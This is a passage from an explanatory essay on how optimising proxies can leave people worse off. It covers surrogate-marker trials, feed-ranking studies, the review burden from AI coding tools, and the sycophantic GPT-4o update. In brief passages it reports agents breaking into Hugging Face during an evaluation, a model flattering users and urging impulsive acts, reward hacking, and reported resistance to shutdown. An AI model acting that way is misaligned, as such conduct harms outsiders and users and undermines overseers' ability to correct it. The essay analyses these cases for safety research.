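Fixing the proxy in advance matters even more. In the simple case, the designer needs 5.5 bits for every group because any of the L groups might turn out to be the attainable one. A designer who could choose the proxy after learning which group was attainable would need about 5.5 bits in total. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that designers should be able to do better by updating the objective as the agent acts, but leave that case to future work.

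### Why limited capability can be worth more

The same paper has a more encouraging result, Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*. They start from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the random choice).

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. By the theorem, however few bits of information the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit gives an expected true reward above V₀ at some λ above zero. The only requirement is that some of the uninformed policies may turn out to be better than others.

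When λ is small, the agent behaves almost at random, which is mostly harmless. A proxy with even a little correct information then makes the better policies slightly more likely, and true reward rises. As λ grows, the agent concentrates on the outcomes that score highest on the proxy. In the simple case, 90 per cent of randomly chosen policies are safe but only 1 per cent of outcomes are, so an agent that searches through all attainable outcomes loses the protection of behaving randomly. If the proxy contains too little information to make up for this, the agent's greater capability brings true reward below V₀, even though the proxy hasn't changed.

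Like Aouad and colleagues' result about unlimited divergence, this theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists. It gives no value for λ, and the gain may be tiny if the designer conveys very little. It also doesn't cover every proxy. Proxy B in Wahi's example, for instance, lowers true reward at every λ above zero. Developers therefore have to measure true utility at several levels of optimisation, starting with a very low one, to find out whether their own proxy has a safe range and where it ends.

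## Measuring a system against going without it

Measuring true utility at several levels of optimisation shows which version of a system is best. Finding out whether people should have the system at all requires comparing people who have it with similar people who don't, over the same period. Budgets, floors and error distributions can only help predict the result of that comparison.

The comparison is most reliable when people are assigned at random to have the system or go without it. If people choose for themselves, the groups may differ from the start. Lonely people may spend more time on social media, and would look worse off even if it had no effect on them. Random assignment roughly evens out such differences when the groups are large. The group without the system then gives a direct estimate of the baseline, including any changes that would have happened anyway.

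### A drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Many heart attack survivors have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors had reason to hope that drugs that suppress the beats would save lives. Suppression was the proxy for survival, the outcome patients and doctors wanted.

Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, were already on the market. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, recalls that manufacturers promoted them vigorously and that doctors often used them to suppress benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. A pilot study of about 500 patients had compared drugs with placebo, but it was meant to prepare for a larger trial and could not show whether suppression prolonged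 life.

The larger trial began enrolling patients in 1987. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes its design. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They all first took a drug that both they and their doctors knew was active. Only those who tolerated it and whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

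So everyone in the main trial was someone in whom the proxy had responded well. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had reached this stage. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the result for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months: 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, which break down as follows:

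| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is worse than the baseline by about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Many were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, and others followed new heart attacks. Fainting, non-fatal heart attacks and other non-fatal events were equally common in both groups, so counting only those events would not have revealed the harm.

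Without the placebo group, the drugs would probably have looked successful. Some deaths are expected after a heart attack, and a doctor who lost one patient in 12 could not have known that it would have been one in 29 without the drugs. Comparing patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress with patients whose beats were hard to suppress would have been misleading. Across this trial and its successor, the easy group had a 41 per cent lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, and most of that difference remained after adjusting for age, heart function and other differences between the groups. A doctor could easily have taken easy suppression as a sign that the drug was working, when it was a sign of a healthier heart.

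The successor trial tested a third drug, moricizine, and also stopped early. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. For the longer phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests with the drug and 42 with placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most of the evidence of harm therefore came from the first two weeks. The first trial had no placebo group during the corresponding period, because every patient took a drug before randomisation.

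These results cover a narrow group of patients, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied them too broadly, to people with other heart conditions. The death toll outside the trial is uncertain. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats a claim that flecainide killed more than 50,000 people. At the trial's rate, that would require treating about a million heart-attack survivors for ten months each. Many of the people taking these drugs had other conditions, so the 50,000 figure is at best a rough guess.

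### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers call a marker that stands in for the outcome a *surrogate*. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines a *surrogate paradox* as a case in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. All three statements can be true together because they are about averages. A looser version requires only that a better surrogate be associated with a better outcome. According to the review in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that this association doesn't guarantee that a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the outcome.

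This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome directly. Suppose 5 per cent of patients with regular heartbeats die, and 10 per cent of those with irregular ones. A drug raises the number of patients with regular heartbeats from 200 in 1,000 to 800, which by itself would cut deaths from 90 to 60. If the drug also fatally poisons 40 patients who would otherwise have lived, deaths rise to 100.

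The association may also come from a common cause. If scarring of the heart causes both extra beats and sudden death, and the beats are harmless, then suppressing them saves nobody, and any side effect of the drug makes patients worse off.

The least obvious case arises when the treatment improves the marker in people who gain little from the improvement and worsens it in people who depend on it. This requires neither side effects nor a harmless marker. Chen and colleagues constructed a numerical example, which Yin and colleagues reproduce. Of 1,000 patients, 300 are fragile and 700 are sturdy, and doctors can't tell which is which. A regular heartbeat raises a fragile patient's chance of survival from 0 to 98 per cent, and a sturdy patient's from 98 to 99 per cent.

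| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile patients with regular heartbeats | 294 | 237 |
| Sturdy patients with regular heartbeats | 14 | 693 |
| Fragile patients who survive | 288 | 232 |
| Sturdy patients who survive | 686 | 693 |
| All survivors | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients with regular heartbeats, from 308 to 930. A regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points on average. Yet 49 more patients die, because the drug makes 57 fragile patients' heartbeats irregular, and the 679 sturdy patients whose heartbeats it corrects would nearly all have survived anyway.

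A doctor who saw only treated patients would be impressed that 99 per cent of those with regular heartbeats survive, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Among untreated patients, the figures are 98 and 97 per cent. The drug lowers patients' chance of survival, even though it makes a regular heartbeat a much better predictor of who will survive.

### Predicting the outcome without the trial

Trials that wait for deaths are slow and expensive, so statisticians have looked for conditions under which a good result on the surrogate is enough. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that together rule out the paradox:

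- In each group, patients with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes.
- The treatment doesn't lower the chance of exceeding any given level of the surrogate.
- Among patients with the same level of the surrogate, those who had the treatment have better outcomes than those who didn't.

Under the first two conditions, treatment moves patients towards surrogate levels with better outcomes. Under the third, treatment doesn't worsen outcomes at any level. In the example, the first two hold but the third fails badly. Of the patients with irregular heartbeats, 97 per cent survive without the drug and only 10 per cent with it.

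Researchers can check the third condition directly only by following treated patients until they know who survived, and by then they can simply compare survival in the two groups. The conditions are more useful when earlier trials of similar treatments followed patients that long, but researchers still have to argue that the new treatment is similar enough to the earlier ones.

Yin and colleagues propose a test that needs no outcomes from treated patients. In its basic form, it applies when the surrogate and the outcome are each simply good or bad, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Let γ be the average effect of the surrogate on the outcome, which researchers must know from earlier work. The paradox can't occur if γ is greater than the sum of two shares: treated patients with a bad surrogate, and untreated patients with both a good surrogate and a good outcome.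 (A second threshold also suffices, but in this example it is higher.)

The two shares here are 0.070 and 0.302, which add up to 0.372. Since γ is only 0.301, the test doesn't rule out harm. From the same data, the worst-case formula gives a fall in survival of up to 7.1 percentage points, and the actual fall is 4.9. Knowing that a surrogate helps on average is therefore not enough to rule out harm, because the effect also has to be large. Yin and colleagues prove that the test is nearly as good as possible, in the sense that whenever it fails, the paradox is consistent with the data. But if a new drug has an unknown side effect, it doesn't act only through the surrogate, as the basic test assumes, and the test may give the wrong answer.

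A surrogate can also fail for one treatment and work for another. Yin and colleagues cite a finding that cholesterol-lowering drugs raised overall mortality, but statins, a later class of drugs, lowered both cholesterol and deaths in large trials. Past harm from optimising a proxy is therefore weak evidence against the next system that optimises it.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies can usually measure clicks, replies and time spent, and they rank posts by predicting these. Evidence about rankings, about individuals who quit and about whole communities comes from separate comparisons with different baselines, though critics of social media often cite it as if it all supported the same conclusion.

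For ranking, the natural baseline is a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a person follows. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a single random order.

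Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Tweets from the ranked feed left people feeling worse about their political opponents, and people did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose. An earlier version, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), also reports that, across all the feeds collected, the ranked versions contained 1,236 more tweets by Elon Musk than the chronological ones, and 518 fewer by the news agency Reuters.

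On these attributes, the ranked feed did worse than the chronological baseline. Its true utility may not have been lower, though, because other results favour the ranked feed. Its tweets made readers happier as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious, and earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform when it ranked their feeds. Time spent is only the proxy, but it may partly reflect enjoyment.

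Milli and colleagues also assembled a third feed from the tweets that users said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, though possibly more posts that agreed with the user's views. This is evidence that the engagement feed was worse than another possible ranking, but it doesn't show that it was worse than the chronological feed.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of the same platform, by then called X, in the autumn of 2024. They compared the values users said they held, such as caring or tradition, with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated with users' own at −0.15. The ranking therefore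 moved feeds away from users' stated values, though the result doesn't show how much worse off anyone was. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and only −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply to posts they object to, and the platform's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". The posts that Democrats liked or shared matched their values, but the posts they replied to did not. Epstein and colleagues observed behaviour without changing any feed, and they say their explanation still needs a causal test.

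In both studies, people rated posts or researchers analysed them, but nobody's feed was changed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did change people's feeds in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), randomly assigning about 5,000 American users in 2023 to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on some political questions became more conservative. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect. One reason seems to be that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. People can reasonably disagree about whether such a change in opinion is a harm, but the asymmetry shows that a system's effects can continue after people stop using it.

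### Leaving a platform alone, and leaving together

People with a chronological feed are still using a social network, so researchers have paid people to leave the network to find out whether they would be better off without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 American elections and asked how much money each would want for deactivating their account for four weeks. They then paid a randomly chosen group of the 61 per cent who would accept less than $102 to deactivate.

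Those who left gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 54th percentile. They also became less politically polarised but knew less about the news.

People who kept their accounts therefore had slightly lower well-being than the baseline but knew more about current events. Whether Facebook lowered true utility depends on how much weight each attribute gets. The participants' own valuations are evidence that it didn't, since people wanted substantial payments to give up something that was apparently making them a little less happy. They may have been wrong about its effect on them, or they may have cared about things that a well-being survey doesn't measure. The comparison also left out the 39 per cent who valued Facebook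 most, who might have lost more by leaving.

A larger pair of trials produced smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on about 35,000 users before the 2020 election. In each trial, one group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the comparison group did so for only the first week. The longer absence improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Participants knew which group they were in, because a placebo was not possible, and people who expect to feel better offline may report that they do.

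These trials measure what happens to someone who leaves while everyone they know stays. Suppose students' welfare is 10 if their campus has no platform and 8 if they all use one, but a student who quits alone drops to 5 because the others organise everything online. A trial that removed a few students would measure a benefit of 3 per user from the platform, although all of them would gain 2 if it disappeared.

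Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this pattern in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, they asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others stayed. They also asked how students valued having everyone leave, themselves included. Students had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect what they were paid and asked to do. On average, users wanted $59 to leave TikTok alone and $47 to leave Instagram alone, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave TikTok and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

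By these users' own valuations, both platforms leave them worse off than they would be on a campus without the platform, yet each user still has good reason to stay. A product can therefore harm all its users even though they would want money to give it up, which is the usual evidence that a product benefits them. The main weakness of these valuations is that the students hadn't tried the world they were valuing. Four weeks without TikTok on one campus is also very different from a society in which nobody ever had it.

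The spread of Facebook from college to college provides some evidence of its effect on whole communities. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' mental health before and after their college gained access, with colleges still without it as controls. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. Colleges did not get access at random. Facebook in 2004 to 2006 also had none of the ranking that people now worry about, so the result is weak evidence about current feeds. Unlike the deactivation trials, the estimate does include the effects students had on each other.

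### Designing the comparison

A developer can create a comparison group, called a *holdout group*, by withholding the system from a random share of people when everyone else gets it. Most companies already run short trials of this kind to see whether a new feature raises the proxy. To judge net harm, the developer has to keep the holdout going for longer, and its members should never have had the system, given what Gauthier and colleagues found about switching it off.

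When Twitter introduced ranked feeds in 2016, it kept a random holdout group of users on chronological feeds, which came to include nearly two million active accounts. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022) to measure how much further politicians' tweets travelled with ranking. They didn't measure whether people were better off, so even a holdout this large left open whether ranking did net harm.

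The groups in a trial have to be large enough to detect the harm in question, so a small trial that finds no harm may have missed it. By the usual standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), fewer than 400 patients in each group would have been enough to detect the increase in deaths caused by encainide and flecainide. Detecting a change of 0.06 standard deviations in well-being takes about 4,400 people in each group, and detecting a rise in a rare harm from 1 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500.

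The comparison group also has to go without the thing being decided on. Yin and colleagues describe a trial in which 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes aimed for a systolic blood pressure below either 120 or 140. Both groups were treated, so the trial could show whether doctors should aim for the lower target, but not whether patients were better off with treatment than without it.

The assessor should choose the outcomes before seeing the results, and should include the attributes that the proxy omits. Milli and colleagues preregistered their main hypotheses, which made it harder to report only the outcomes that matched their expectations. The assessor should also count everyone randomly assigned to the system, including those who stopped using it. If people stop using a system because it harms them, comparing only those who continue will make it look safer than it is.

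Some harms take years to appear. Suppose a system gives people 1 unit of benefit every year and does harm that is 0 in the first year and grows by half a unit a year. A one-year trial would show a gain of 1, but the yearly net effect falls to zero in the third year, and by the end of the fifth year the harm has cancelled all the benefit. A developer who can't wait that long can deploy the system and keep the holdout, as long as somebody checks the results regularly and has the authority to stop the deployment. The arrhythmia trial had a safety board independent of the investigators and the manufacturers. The board reviewed the interim data and recognised the excess deaths after patients had been followed for an average of ten months, which was shorter than the planned follow-up.

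The comparison has to include people outside the trial if the system can affect them. Suppose that 200 of a town's 1,000 drivers get a navigation app that saves them 4 minutes a day each by sending them down side streets, and that the extra traffic delays each of the other 800 by 2 minutes. Comparing the two groups would make the app look like a gain of 6 minutes a day per user. But the town as a whole loses 800 minutes a day, because the app saves its users a total of 800 minutes and delays everyone else by a total of 1,600.

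To detect such a loss, researchers have to give the app to some towns and not to others, and measure everybody in both groups. Each town then counts as roughly one observation, so a trial with thousands of drivers in two towns may still be too small.

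## How well the conditions fit current AI systems

Even if nobody has run a trial, an assessor can check whether a system meets the assumptions behind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems. The theorems predict harm when a system draws on a fixed resource, its proxy omits something people value, and the system can push that thing very low. The system must also keep the same proxy throughout and optimise it to the limit without anyone stepping in. Current AI systems meet some of these assumptions much better than others. A system that fails one can still do harm, but the theorems no longer predict that it will.

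### Reviewers' time as a shared resource

AI coding tools provide good evidence of a shared resource, the time people have to check what the tools write. Programmers submit changes to a codebase as *pull requests*, which colleagues normally review before merging them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The officer measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month, an explicit proxy with a public target.

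By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Part of that rise may have had other causes. After comparing developers with their own earlier work and with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times, and some of their other methods give a much smaller effect. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Here is roughly what that meant for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

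| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by nobody | 11 | 99 |

With the tools, people reviewed more code than before, but they couldn't keep up, and the number of pull requests that no person looked at rose about ninefold. The company used automated reviewers to fill the gap, and these covered 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end. Automated review enlarges the shared resource if it is as good as human review, but nobody at the company had established that it was.

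There is no clear sign of a net loss. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about level. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they "cannot rule out quality costs", since they had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also chose a favourable case, a company that was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

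*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between proxy and outcome among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work on their own, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and made only 30 per cent more releases of finished software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the marketplaces.

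Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on turning it into products, and let the amount of finished software be

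(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

This formula has an elasticity of 0.25. If code (C) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26 per cent. The extra code is mostly wasted, but it does no harm as long as H stays the same. If a company also cuts H by more than about 21 per cent, output falls below its starting level however much code the tools write. The weak link that limits the gain from AI therefore also makes it easier to do net harm by cutting human effort. So far, Demirer and colleagues' results look like waste rather than net harm, since releases went up and use didn't go down.

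At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one of the two main AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That money is a small net loss if use of the resulting software doesn't grow. But use may just be slow to grow, because people take time to discover new apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether use is lagging for this reason or because the additional apps are poor.

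These comparisons at least use a suitable baseline, which is what developers produce without the tools. Marklund and colleagues discuss a similar idea, comparing an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human, and credit it to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy.

### What the GPT-4o update left out

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing the user. It flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down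 ratings in ChatGPT.

Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

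The reward during training was closer to the tradeoff proxies of Cross and colleagues, which include every attribute but weight them wrongly, than to the proxies in Theorem 1, which ignore some attributes completely. This is because the main signal still counted against sycophancy, but not enough.

When OpenAI later decided whether to release the model, none of its tests measured sycophancy. The standard tests mostly gave good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went by the users' reactions and released it, a decision it afterwards called wrong. The company had therefore used a proxy both to train the model and to approve it, and the same preference for agreeable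 answers could raise the score each time.

A developer who combines many reward signals is less likely to leave something out than the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, who used two attributes out of four. But all these signals come from the developer or the users, and the system may also affect other people. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the task's score did not count the harm to outsiders. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), the agents were concerned with whether the scorer would accept a correct answer.

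### How low the floors are

Theorem 2 predicts a loss only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. For most ChatGPT users, it probably can't, because they can ignore a flattering answer or close the app. The worst outcome is far more serious for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of them, that would have been 500 people a week, and a test on a small number of users would almost certainly have missed such a rare harm.

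In its accounts, OpenAI compares the update only with the version it replaced, so its withdrawal is very little evidence about whether people were worse off with the update than without ChatGPT.

Developers can usually undo a bad change to software, which limits the harm it can do. Marklund and colleagues accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that developers can usually patch the proxy afterwards. Software that controls an energy grid, as in their example, could do much more harm.

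They argue that an incompetent agent is harmless there partly because it would need considerable skill even to get a pull request accepted. Coding tools now have that skill. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were labelled as written by AI, and developers merged them as often as the others. That company makes customer-support software, and its developers were still directing the tools, so its floors were very different from those of an energy grid. But if a grid operator adopted the same tools and review habits, it could no longer rely on the tools' incompetence for protection.

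### Whether the proxy stays the same

Developers of commercial AI systems change their proxies over a year or so, so they have little in common with a designer who writes down an objective once and leaves the system to pursue it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new training, and says it is always experimenting with new reward signals. After withdrawing the April 2025 update, it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

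The assumption is more realistic within a single training run. Marklund and colleagues note that developers typically train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. The model keeps whatever habits it learned from the proxy until the next update. A public target can be harder to change than a reward signal. The coding company's target was still in force after ten months, although by then reviewers were commenting on only about a fifth of pull requests.

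Revising a proxy also doesn't always improve it. The sycophantic update was a revision that OpenAI made to take better account of what users wanted. A company that keeps changing its proxy can only be confident of avoiding harm if it notices when a change makes things worse, and OpenAI's tests suggested that this change was an improvement.

### How far optimisation goes

Complete optimisation is the least realistic of the assumptions. The developers at the coding company could have greatly increased their count of pull requests by splitting their work into tiny pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes also rose faster than those for routine maintenance. He and colleagues couldn't check whether some of the bug fixes repaired faults that the AI tools had introduced,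 but nobody seems to have pushed the proxy anywhere near its limit.

Developers of language models deliberately limit optimisation by stopping training early or using a KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues add that a frozen model isn't explicitly optimising anything while people use it, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

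The GPT-4o update shows that over-optimisation can begin long before the limit. The update came from an ordinary round of training, and people noticed the decline within days. Neth points out that developers already put AI systems under a great deal of optimisation pressure, which will probably increase if they keep using more computing power.

Demirer and colleagues found that the tools' effect on commits, a proxy, can grow quickly. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the increase in releases grew too, from 10 per cent with autocomplete alone to 30 per cent with all three tools. An outcome past its peak should fall as the tools become more powerful, and there is no sign of that yet.

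### Whether anyone can step in

In the model, nobody can interrupt the system, but OpenAI interrupted GPT-4o quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and watched how people used it over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that GPT-4o receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was in use for about five days, counting from when the first users received it to when the last users stopped using it.

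The old model could be restored because the flattery was easy to see in the answers, and because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT and still had the previous version. Going back would not have helped much if the harm had taken years to appear, as some people suspect is true of social media, or if users had been running their own copies. Even in this case, restoring the old model couldn't undo what people had done on the new one's advice.

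Intervention also depends on people checking the system's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. People reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of pull requests from "fleet operators", whose work appears to be the most automated, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024. Reviewers were also writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had written it.

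Most people who use AI to write code still have colleagues who check it, but the most automated work gets the least checking. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" may not catch much. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after the target.

Neth raises two further difficulties. If true utility falls, people have to work out whether the system caused it, since a natural disaster or deliberate interference could have the same effect. A system might also resist being switched off. Researchers have reported some resistance to shutdown in current language models, though Neth notes that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks making sure we can switch a system off is probably easier than finding a perfect proxy. In the GPT-4o case, resistance played no part, and the main obstacle was that OpenAI didn't at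 first know it had a reason to intervene.

### The dispute over realism

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* fundamentally disagreed with how it set up the problem. The reviewer thought the model assumed an AI that could perform any task, which no system could do in 2020 and perhaps none ever would. The reviewer argued that engineers build a system for a specific, limited task, and that creating and testing a suitable objective is part of their job. The reviewer also doubted that a single score computed from a fixed list of numbers could represent what people want. Another reviewer thought the setting was too restricted to apply directly to any real problem in reinforcement learning, but liked it as a way to build intuition. Both raised their scores for the paper after Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed changes.

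The point about narrow tasks has become much weaker since then. People use ChatGPT for almost anything, and OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the sycophantic update was how many of them had begun to ask for deeply personal advice. OpenAI had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus of its work. When a system's uses change this quickly, engineers can't test for all of them in advance.

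The point about testing and revision has held up better. Testing failed in April 2025, but revision worked, and the episode was over within a week. The coding company also adapted to its large number of pull requests, though in a way that may have drawbacks that aren't yet apparent. Neither case resembles a system that pursues a fixed proxy until everything else has fallen to its minimum.

Neither Neth nor Marklund and colleagues claim that current AI systems meet the conditions. Their argument is about where AI systems are heading. Besides growing optimisation pressure, Neth points to the scale of deployment, since a failure matters far more in a system used worldwide than in one person's decisions. However, scale multiplies gains as well as losses, so it doesn't by itself make a net loss more likely. It mainly makes trial and error more harmful, because a mistake reaches hundreds of millions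 of people before anyone can correct it.

Marklund and colleagues rely more on capability. They worry that a very capable agent has so many ways to exploit a proxy that nobody could list them all beforehand, and that some would be too harmful to learn from afterwards. On this view, we should expect a long record of minor, fixable failures from systems that are not yet capable enough to cause major ones. The reviewer could reply that we should expect the same record if testing and revision work.

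To tell these explanations apart, we need evidence about how failures change as systems become more capable. Researchers could train increasingly capable models on the same reward, then measure what the reward omits and how well people do without any model. If people gain at every level, the reviewer's confidence in ordinary engineering looks justified. Marklund and colleagues' theory would gain support if the weaker models helped people and the strongest ones left them worse off than having no model.

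The history of failures after release would favour the reviewer if developers caught a growing share of problems before release and the old ones stayed fixed. It would favour Neth and Marklund and colleagues if patched failures kept returning in new forms, or if each new failure took longer to notice than the last. One withdrawal can't establish either trend.

Software companies could probably provide an answer soonest, because many of them already record outages and security flaws. He and colleagues did not see these records for the company they studied. If outages stay rare for several years while people review less and less of the code, automated review was an adequate replacement for human review. If outages become more common while merged pull requests keep rising, the company was giving up reliability all along, and its flat rate of reversed changes was a poor measure of the loss.

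## Choosing whether to withhold, limit or revise

A developer who fears that a system will leave people worse off can restrict what it changes, revise its proxy, keep it close to familiar behaviour or stop it early, instead of withholding it altogether. Researchers have proved guarantees for several of these responses, but each guarantee depends on people knowing certain facts about true utility. The choice of response therefore depends largely on which of those facts people know.

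### Switching off at once

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the human can step in at regular intervals. Each time, the human sees what the robot has done so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or send an OFF signal, which stops all change. By their Proposition 3, sending the signal immediately has the best worst case. They say this yields "0 utility", meaning no gain over the starting state.

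Suppose the human lets the robot run, knowing only that it will raise the proxy. The robot might raise an attribute included in the proxy at a tiny rate ε and lower an omitted one at the rate 1/ε. The proxy rises, but true utility falls if ε is small enough. This can happen however short the interval between checks is.

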